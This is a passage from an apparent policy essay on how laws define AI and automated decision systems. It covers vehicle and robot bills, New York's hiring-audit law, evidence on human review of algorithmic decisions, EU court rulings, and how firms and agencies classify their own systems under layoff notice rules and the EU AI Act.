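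Nevada made a similar mistake with its 2012 driverless-car law. Luxury carmakers protested that the loose definition of an autonomous vehicle covered technology already in their cars, and the legislature passed a revised version the next year. Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo calling it the first definition of AI he had seen in a state statute.

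Federal vehicle safety standards have the opposite fault. They are written as if only people drive, so Casey and Lemley warn that they may exclude "the best drivers on the road". Stanford CIS's *Feds Say They'll Count Computers As Human Drivers* describes a letter in which federal regulators partly fixed this without a new statute, by accepting that a computer could be the driver. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving vehicles, thought the letter was historic but warned that "the devil is in the details", and the standards run to about a thousand pages. The episode gives some support to the preference for regulators over legislators.

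California's law on social media bots, Casey and Lemley's best-known target, is a weaker example. They argue that it defines "bot" so broadly that a smartphone might turn its owner into one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* makes the same kind of objection to any definition based purely on automation, which would cover vacation responders, scheduled tweets and the voice-to-text programs that some disabled people use. But California's law prohibits only using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, which limits the harm from its overly broad definition. A vacation responder would not break the law even if it counted as a bot.

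### Robots with the wrong number of legs

In November 2025 Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act, a bill on the security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. They wanted to leave out robot vacuums, self-driving cars and fixed factory arms, so they defined a humanoid by its shape, as a robot with a head, torso, arms and legs, or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". The GUARD Act of 2026 would have intelligence agencies assess whether certain robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs" belong on a federal list of equipment that threatens national security.

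The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) notes that several companies now sell robots with two arms and a wheeled base, known as "mermaids". A court would have to decide whether a mermaid resembles a human silhouette. The GUARD Act's definition clearly excludes it, along with six-legged robots. Yet a robot with the same cameras, software and remote connection would pose the same risk of someone abroad taking control or collecting data, whether it had legs or wheels.

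A rule about conduct would instead target the remote access or the transfer of data. It would probably also cover a robot vacuum with a camera, which the senators wanted to exclude, although it isn't obvious why a camera is safer on a vacuum. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers to improve the definitions, and has published a classification of robots with wording that legislators can copy into bills.

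In 2016, the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart proposed a general definition of robots as "non-biological autonomous agents", which they thought could be a useful basis for regulation. They also warned against what they called the "Android Fallacy", the idea that robots are "just like people" and that humanoid robots differ from others in some meaningful way.

Their definition would treat walking, rolling and six-legged robots alike, which avoids the main fault of both bills. But it would arguably exclude a robot that a person steers from another country, because that robot is not acting autonomously, and remote control is one of the risks that worry people. A definition that suits a law on accidents can therefore fail in a law on espionage. This is a reason to avoid a single definition for all purposes, though drafters could still write one for a particular risk.

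### New York's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City council member, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. He introduced it because he could not answer constituents' questions about what the software had decided. Four days before the Council passed the bill that December, an amendment dropped the publication requirement and created a task force to make recommendations. The task force had 18 months to answer six questions, including how to identify the automated decision systems that the city should oversee (Richardson, 2019, *Confronting Black Boxes*).

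The law's definition, as quoted in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), covered computerized algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions", whether or not they involved machine learning. Unlike Richardson's later narrow definition, it did not limit the kind of decision.

A year after the mayor set up the task force, its members were still not sure how to define these systems, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Bias and secrecy among pitfalls of NYC's algorithm use, experts say*. Its chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told the City Council that members had flagged everything from sophisticated machine learning to "calculators and advanced Excel spreadsheets". He said the task force didn't know which systems the city used and had no plan to list them. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a member from outside government says the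 outside members repeatedly argued that a tool's purpose should decide whether it counted, so that a spreadsheet could.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) recommended in its final report that the city build up its expertise, widen public discussion and formalize its management of these systems. The task force acknowledged that its members had not agreed on every relevant issue. The mayor then created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer.

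The definition was probably not the task force's only obstacle, although Casey and Lemley could cite it as a body that lost time over defining a term. Groups outside the task force had reached a consensus on a definition by August 2018, three months after the mayor named the members, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019). In March 2019 the city's comptroller simply asked for information about eight types of system. In April the AI Now Institute, a research group, published a chart of the systems it knew about. The task force had no such list from the city, so its members had to argue about spreadsheets in general and could not test a definition against what agencies were doing.

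### Rules about effects

Conduct rules work best when people can recognize the harm without knowing how the machine works. Ticket scalpers, for example, use software to buy seats faster than fans can. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 prohibits getting around the controls on ticketing websites, such as puzzles meant to stop automated buyers, without defining a "scalper bot." A scalper can therefore break the law by hiring people to evade a site's purchase limits, as well as by using software. The federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices is broader still. Hartzog (2015) argues in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that ban, is the best agency to protect people who buy robots.

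Employment law has a well-developed rule that covers software without defining it. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group, such as women or older workers. Nobody has to prove that the employer intended this. A minimum height, a strength test or a piece of software can have a disparate impact.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs as claims clerks, and 60 men and 30 women pass the first screening. The selection rate is 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women, so the women's rate is 67 percent of the men's. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 80 percent is generally evidence of disparate impact. The employer can answer that the screening is job-related and necessary to the business, but the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method was available. The arithmetic is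 the same whether the screening is done by a neural network, a spreadsheet or a recruiter. Derek Mobley's claims against Workday rest on this rule.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *EEOC Reminds Employers That Automated Decision-Making Systems Might Discriminate* analyzes guidance that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published in 2023. It notes that the guidance listed many kinds of software that do not involve AI, and that employers might wonder whether their tools were covered. That uncertainty did little harm, because the underlying law applies to every selection method. An employer whose tool was not on the list was still liable for its results, typically even when another firm had supplied the software.

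The rule's weakness is that somebody has to discover the effect. The calculation requires selection rates for the whole applicant pool, and a rejected applicant knows only their own result. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the EEOC rarely investigates hiring without a complaint, and people are less likely to complain about a process they can't see. Enforcement also depends on politics. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, although the rule remains in the statute and workers can still sue.

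New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit comparing selection rates, so that disparities can be found before anyone complains. The city had to specify which tools needed an audit, which led to the disputes over "substantially assist". Federal rules instead based coverage on the size of the employer's workforce. As Davis Wright Tremaine described them in 2023, employers with at least 100 workers had to keep hiring records and analyze their hiring every year for adverse impact.

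### Verbs need definitions too

A law that does not mention robots can still require a court to decide what a machine is capable of, because some words carry assumptions about who can do what they describe. In 1987 a Maryland court had to decide whether a state tax on food sold where there was a "performance" applied to the restaurant chain Chuck E. Cheese, whose life-size mechanical puppets sang and danced. Calo recounts in *What the past of robotics law says about its future* that the court discussed at length what a performance is and why a robot could not show the spontaneity it requires.

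Another court did better when a salvage company sought exclusive rights in 1989 to a wreck full of gold from the California Gold Rush. Salvagers usually established such rights by diving to a wreck or raising it, but only unmanned submarines could reach this one. Slate's *What the History of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* (2016) reports that the court created a doctrine of "telepossession", under which a company can possess a wreck through its machines. The judges considered the purpose of possession and didn't need to define a robot.

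Calo (2016) is nonetheless pessimistic about leaving such questions to courts, concluding in *Robots in American Law* that judges on the whole hold "poor, increasingly outdated views about robots". Casey and Lemley's criteria might improve on the judges' intuitions, but a case-by-case approach still leaves the law unsettled until someone sues, and the first firm sued pays the legal costs of clarifying it.

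### What is left for definitions to do

Duties to send a notice, commission an audit or register a system apply before any harm occurs, so the law has to specify in advance which cases they cover. It can sometimes do this without defining a class of machines. US credit law, for example, requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, whether it was based on a loan officer's hunch or a regression score, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by arguing about what counts as AI.

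Extending such a duty to every decision, however it is made, would be expensive. If 300 people apply for one job, the employer would have to explain 299 rejections, including those made by hand. A legislature can reduce that cost by limiting the duty to software, but it must then define the software. Other duties make no sense without a definition, such as a duty to notify workers that software scored them or a city's duty to keep a register of algorithms. Without a definition, the register would have to cover every method officials use to make decisions, including their own judgment.

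Laws also need to identify who is responsible for the conduct. A rule against running a red light does not settle who pays the fine when the car was driving itself. According to Insurance Journal, some US laws define the driver by where a person sits, so someone can be liable without having steered. Britain's automated vehicle law uses a separate term, the "authorised self-driving entity", to identify who is responsible.

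A tax on automation needs a definition too, because officials have to measure either the lost jobs or a proxy for them, such as tokens.

Schuett would keep definitions but stop using the term "AI" to set a law's scope. Policymakers would start from the risk they want to reduce and name its main causes, such as a technical approach (reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards), an application or a capability. Weitzel, who doubts that laws aimed directly at AI systems can meet their objectives, mentions alternatives such as regulating AI companies, the infrastructure they use or the harms that result. Only regulating harms avoids the problem of definition, because a law on AI companies or infrastructure has to say which ones it covers. Senator Warner's bill, for example, needed a 20 percent test to define an AI data center.

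Casey and Lemley's advice to keep definitions short-lived works better where a change in definition is easy to adapt to. A city that redefines the systems in its register mostly has to send agencies a new form. But a carmaker designs a model years before selling it, so if the definition of a driver could expire in the meantime, the company might build a car that it can't legally sell.

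## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

Laws that apply based on how much of a decision a human makes assume that a reviewer adds judgment. California's privacy rule, for example, exempts a decision once a competent person has considered it. Critics reply that a busy reviewer who sees the software's score will usually agree with it, so the company avoids the law while the worker or borrower gets the same result the software would have given. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, and doubts that having a person look at the output is enough to preserve accountability.

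Part of this dispute is factual. It depends on how often reviewers overrule software, and on whether they overrule it in the right cases.

### Looking for audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 should have produced some evidence, since an employer must publish a yearly bias audit if its hiring software carries enough weight relative to human judgment. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked what employers had published a few months after the law took effect in July 2023. For the study, 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice telling applicants about the software. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence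 about warehouses or restaurants.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law, a situation they called "null compliance." Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it but concluded that the law did not cover them because their recruiters' judgment counted for more. Others may have broken the law because they had never heard of it or because they preferred the risk of a fine to publishing evidence of discrimination. A few may have complied where the researchers couldn't see it, for example by emailing the notice to applicants.

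They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such software elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Several documents that the students took for notices were actually statements that the employer didn't use such tools or didn't rely on them *solely*. An employer that doesn't rely solely on a tool can still be covered, because the law also applies when the tool's score outweighs every other factor.

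Of the 386 ratios between groups' selection rates in the audits that employers published, only nine fell below the four-fifths mark. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Local Law 144 does not forbid a low ratio, but a rejected applicant could use one in a discrimination suit, so employers have a reason to withhold an audit that shows one. The fine for not posting an audit is at most about $547,500 a year. The law also does not require an audit to compare recruiters' choices with and without the software, so even full compliance would not have shown whether the recruiters changed the outcome.

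### The comptroller's audit

Unlike the students, the city can interview recruiters and have an employer demonstrate its software, but for two years it mostly waited for complaints. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would take an "education-first" approach.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that suggests one reason for the silence. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department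 had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies.

All 32 companies had already published something, so even the closer check could not have found an employer that published nothing because it wrongly decided its recruiters outweighed its software. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews and demonstrations, which might show how much weight a recruiter gives a score. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint or to study why so few people complain. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is only weak reassurance given how it had looked.

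Samuel Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. By August, these steps had not yet led to a visible campaign on hiring software, and Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to assume that limited enforcement means low risk. It also describes a Connecticut law, in force from October 2027, that borrows from New York's but relies on notices instead of audits, so that law will probably produce even fewer published figures.

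### What people do with a machine's advice

Because compliance records contain so little information about reviewers, the better evidence comes from studies of people making decisions. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that favored no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one group, they followed its preference up to 90 percent of the time. Human reviewers in this experiment therefore passed on most of the AI's bias. The choices affected no real jobs, though, and professional recruiters might be more careful.

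Expertise helps reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 and 46 percent of the time. Several laws call for a reviewer to be trained and have authority to overrule the system, but a reviewer can meet both conditions and still miss about half of its mistakes.

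Reviewers who overrule the software often make the outcome worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding bail. When they departed from it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked and reacted less to dramatic details. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used a job test to hire for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation made worse hires on average.

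The most encouraging results come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave the staff wrong scores for some calls. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions there and compared the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The gap was 9 percent with the staff deciding, and would have been 20 percent if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The staff had the caller's account as well as the score, so they could judge a report on more than the score.

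Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better one when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier. If today's models outdo reviewers on more tasks, adding a reviewer will lower accuracy more often than it did then.

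People may want a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. A dismissed clerk may want someone to hear an explanation and answer for the decision, which none of these studies measured. A reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen doesn't provide that.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a well-known argument against relying on human reviewers. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them because they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. He also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official who signed off.

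Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting one. The agency could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved its case. In 2025, commenting on Google's handling of banned Gmail accounts, he also said that reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule, as summarized in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

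The experiments mostly support Green's first point, but Allegheny County is an exception. His proposal still holds, because a county with those results could pass his test, but the exception is evidence against the broader conclusion some readers draw, that human review is always a formality. His second point applies most strongly to laws that remove their other duties once a reviewer is involved. It applies less to Colorado's 2026 act, under which a person can ask for review after a bad outcome and the company still owes an explanation. Green's remedy is harder to apply to private employers, since no public body approves their software before they buy it.

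### When the score is the decision

European judges have had to decide when a human step is real enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

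According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the difficult question was whether the score counted as a decision, since software produced it but a bank granted or refused the loan. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It then relied on the German court's finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases because the score was too low. When a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself the automated decision.

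The court also worried that splitting a decision between two companies would defeat the applicant's right to an explanation of the logic behind it. If only the bank decided, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give that explanation, and the bank couldn't give it because it generally doesn't know how the score works. Under the court's reading, SCHUFA's scoring is prohibited unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

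In effect, the court looked at what usually happens after a low score, not at whether a bank employee had read the file. A token reviewer is therefore useless as a defense. But the court's approach doesn't distinguish between a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score because its staff defer to the score and one that does so because its staff consider each file and the score is usually right. The court also didn't say how often a bank must depart from the score before the score stops being decisive.

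### The Uber and Ola drivers

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud demanded an explanation under the GDPR. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's claim that software only flagged suspicious activity and that two members of a specialist team had to agree before closing an account. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely disagreed. It considered human involvement in the closures little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

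The company lost because it could not show that the team exercised judgment, though nothing in the case suggests that the team didn't exist. Only the company had the records. Under this approach, a vague description of the review process hurts the company, whereas in New York it had protected employers from scrutiny. In October 2023 the District Court held that Uber still had not given the required explanation and owed €584,000 in penalties.

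In the parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the District Court had already found in 2021 that Ola's system for deducting money from drivers' fares made decisions without human involvement. The appeal court also ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to understand the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against her right to an explanation. An applicant who learns which facts counted against her can at least point out any that are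 wrong, so that a human reviewer can check them.

### Records that would settle it

The first record to ask for is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the software. Calculating it requires a log of each recommendation and each final decision. A rate of zero over thousands of cases strongly suggests that the reviewer adds nothing, but a higher rate proves little by itself. Suppose the insurer's agent recommends whether to pay or refuse each of 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. The table compares two clerks who each overrule it 20 times.

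| Reviewer | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Clerk who overrules 20 claims at random | 1 | 19 | 68 |
| Clerk who picks 20 doubtful claims well | 15 | 5 | 40 |

Two clerks who review an insurer's automated claim decisions can both override 2 percent of them, yet one can make the decisions better and the other worse. To tell which is which, someone has to recheck a sample of claims and find the right answers. An insurance expert can do this by reading the policy and the invoices, but it is much harder in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

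Time per case is easier to collect. A clerk who clears those 1,000 claims in ten eight-hour days has less than five minutes for each, which may be enough for a broken window but far too little for a disputed flood. A very short time can show that the clerk didn't really review a claim, but a clerk can also spend a long time on a claim without really reviewing it.

The most useful comparison is with the reviewer's unaided judgment. The insurer could have clerks decide a random 100 claims before they see the agent's recommendation. If they disagree with the agent on 15 of these, but overrule it on only 2 in 100 once they can see its advice, the advice is changing their minds. Rechecking those claims would show whether it changes them for the better. The test takes little besides the clerks' time, but it would create a document that a refused policyholder's lawyer would want to see. New York's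 employers faced the same choice over their audits, so companies will probably not collect this evidence unless a law requires it or, as in Amsterdam, a court holds its absence against them.

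## What happens when firms and agencies classify themselves

Nearly all the employers that replied to the Cornell researchers had decided that New York City's hiring law did not cover them. Most laws on automation rely on this kind of self-classification, in which the regulated party decides whether a definition covers it.

Self-classification saves officials work because the firm or agency that decides already has the facts. An insurer, for example, knows which tasks its AI agent took over and what its clerks did before, while an official would have to learn this for every firm. But the insurer also gains by answering "not covered", because it usually avoids the audit, notice to staff or bad headline that a "yes" can bring. Uber and Tesla had a similar reason to tell California's vehicle regulator that a person was still supervising the car.

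Income tax also relies on what people report about themselves, but employers and banks send the tax office separate records of wages and interest, so a false return often conflicts with another document. Laws on automation seldom provide a second record against which to check how a firm or agency has classified itself.

### New York's layoff form

Large employers in New York have to file a WARN notice, an advance warning to the state and the workers, before a mass layoff. Since March 2025 the state's labor department has asked those employers to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology. In nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering almost 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees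 with AI?* The count was still zero in May 2026, according to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

One explanation is that AI has caused few mass layoffs in New York. Employers gave ordinary reasons for their layoffs, such as the economy, a lost contract, bankruptcy or relocation. Firms that automate may also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Burns (2026) points out in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?* that such changes may not trigger a layoff notice.

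The other explanation is that employers avoid ticking the box that attributes layoffs to AI. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the employers that filed notices. All three had discussed adopting AI tools, but none ticked the box. This is weak evidence of evasion, because a company can adopt AI in one department and close another for unrelated reasons.

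Employers may also have answered "no" in good faith. As The National Law Review explains, New York never amended its layoff statute to include the question about automation, so an employer might think answering is optional. The state hasn't defined "automation", and an employer might think the box applies only to layoffs caused entirely by it.

These explanations are probably all partly true. But employers are supposed to tick the box even if automation was only one cause of the layoffs, and it seems unlikely that automation played no part at any of the 162 employers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts announced job cuts, attributed 54,836 US cuts to AI in 2025, based on the reasons companies gave.

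### What companies tell investors

That national count has the opposite problem, because a company that is selling less may want investors to believe that AI is replacing its staff. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59 percent admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The survey comes from a résumé website, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the motive is plausible.

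In early 2024, United Parcel Service's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, Fortune (2024) reported. But a company spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports the firm Challenger's count of job cuts that companies blamed on AI, which rose from 54,694 in January to November 2025 to 142,393 in the same months of 2026. The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all announced cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms.

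"Because of AI" can also mean several things. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut about 40 percent of its staff, saying that AI tools let smaller teams do the work. Oracle laid off about 30,000 people the next month to pay for AI data centers and other infrastructure. Both companies could truthfully attribute the cuts to AI, but only Block was saying that software had taken over people's work. New York's question doesn't clearly separate these two reasons.

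### SB 951 and the word "whole"

California's legislature had to choose a causal test when it wrote SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The strength of the test and the size of layoff that counted changed between drafts, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

The insurer's layoff of eight clerks is one test case. For another, suppose a larger insurer lays off 80 of the 200 clerks at one site in a single month. Its agent accounts for about three-quarters of the drop in their work, and declining sales account for the rest. The table applies each version's wording to these layoffs. The early draft's summary uses "directly and primarily due to" for a notice about ending hiring, so the table applies that phrase to layoffs only for comparison.

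| Version | Size of layoff | Link to AI | 8 of 20 clerks | 80 of 200 clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less | "directly and primarily due to" | AI notice, if the insurer has no more than 32 staff in all | AI notice |
| June 2026 draft | 50 workers in 30 days | "caused in whole" | no notice | ordinary layoff notice only |
| Enacted law | 50 workers in 30 days, at a site with at least 75 | "caused in whole or in substantial part" | no notice | ordinary notice with details about AI |

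The small insurer has no obligation under the enacted law, whatever caused the layoffs. The large insurer's obligation depends on the causal test. Under a "caused in whole" test, any other reason for the layoffs, such as the fall in sales, would have exempted it from giving notice.

Business groups objected to that wording, although it favored them. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group argued that nobody could establish that AI was the only cause of a layoff, and pointed out that no employer in New York had attributed layoffs "solely" to AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in its analysis, *SB 951* (2026), that no layoff was ever likely to have AI as its only cause, and widened the test to "in substantial part". But New York had asked only whether automation *contributed*, an even wider test, and still received no positive answers. New York's experience suggests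 that a looser causal test won't be enough to get employers to report.

Under the enacted law, the large insurer must head its notice "This notice is for a technology displacement". It must also list the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost to automation, the tasks that software will do, and the type of technology. The law applies to AI "or other automated technology", so the insurer can't avoid these requirements by arguing that its agent is too simple to count as AI.

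The legislature dropped much of the rest. The June draft would have made the insurer name the agent's developer or seller and let displaced workers bid first for the insurer's other jobs. It would also have made an employer tell the state when it permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. In place of that notice, the enacted law asks the state's employment department for a report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. An insurer that lets 80 clerks retire and hires nobody in their place therefore does not have to report it.

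New York's legislature tried to cover such cases in June 2026. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported that both houses had approved a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. In August the sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's online release *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

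### California's inventory of its own systems

Government agencies also underreport, even though they have no investors to impress and a listing costs them less than an audit costs an employer. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list the "high-risk" automated decision systems that state agencies use. The term covers systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice. An agency that reports a system has to describe the data the system uses and the steps taken to limit harm.

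In the first inventory, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system.

CalMatters (2025) pointed to two systems that seemed to qualify. The corrections department scores most prisoners on their likelihood of reoffending, partly with a program called COMPAS. Over the winter holidays of 2020, the state's unemployment agency paused benefits for 1.1 million people after software scored claims for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves. His department didn't know which algorithms the agencies used.

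The answer also conflicted with estimates by the legislature's staff, who had calculated that a bill requiring risk assessments of similar systems would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That cost is hard to explain if there was nothing to assess. Porat suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, including COMPAS, the unemployment agency's fraud software, and a program that scores prisoners from 1 to 5 based largely on their criminal records. The corrections department bars anyone with a 5 from its community reentry programs. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so the answer reported for COMPAS changed between the two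 inventories even though the system had not.

KPBS reported that the technology department credited the longer list to closer questioning of agencies. But the inventory describes interviews only with agencies that had already reported a system. Such interviews can correct a mistaken "yes", and six agencies withdrew seven systems, but they can't reveal which other agencies wrongly answered "no". Publicity about the first inventory may have done as much as the questioning to lengthen the list.

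Most of the withdrawals look right, such as those of a cybersecurity tool and a system that supported research on traffic. The health department's funding portal is a harder case. The department withdrew it partly on the grounds that it doesn't use machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics to determine who is eligible for money. By that reasoning, a fixed formula such as Robodebt's averaging rule would never appear in the inventory. The department also said that the portal doesn't materially affect any natural person, which would be enough to justify the withdrawal if the money goes only to institutions.

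The law also doesn't cover systems used by the courts or the University of California, LAist reported. CalMatters is compiling its own inventory of state and local systems.

### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU lets developers exempt their own systems openly. Under Article 6(3) of its AI Act, the provider, the Act's term for the developer, can treat a system on the list of high-risk uses as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also do at least one of the following:

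- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment

A provider can never exempt a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The developer of the insurer's agent therefore couldn't exempt the part that scores clerks, but it could probably exempt a program that only converts their monthly reports to a standard format. A program that summarizes those reports for a manager is harder to classify, because the developer could call the summary preparatory work and a clerk could argue that choosing what to leave out is already an evaluation.

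A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that included a lighter registration burden for providers that consider their systems exempt, according to a summary on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents. Without the database, authorities could still have demanded a provider's assessment, but only after discovering that the system existed. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept a registration duty for these providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amendments entered into force in July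 2026.

The amendments also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), so nobody can yet say how many providers will use the exemption or how often they will apply it correctly.

Another amendment gives providers more influence over a separate route into the high-risk category, for AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count, so a manufacturer could be tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience.

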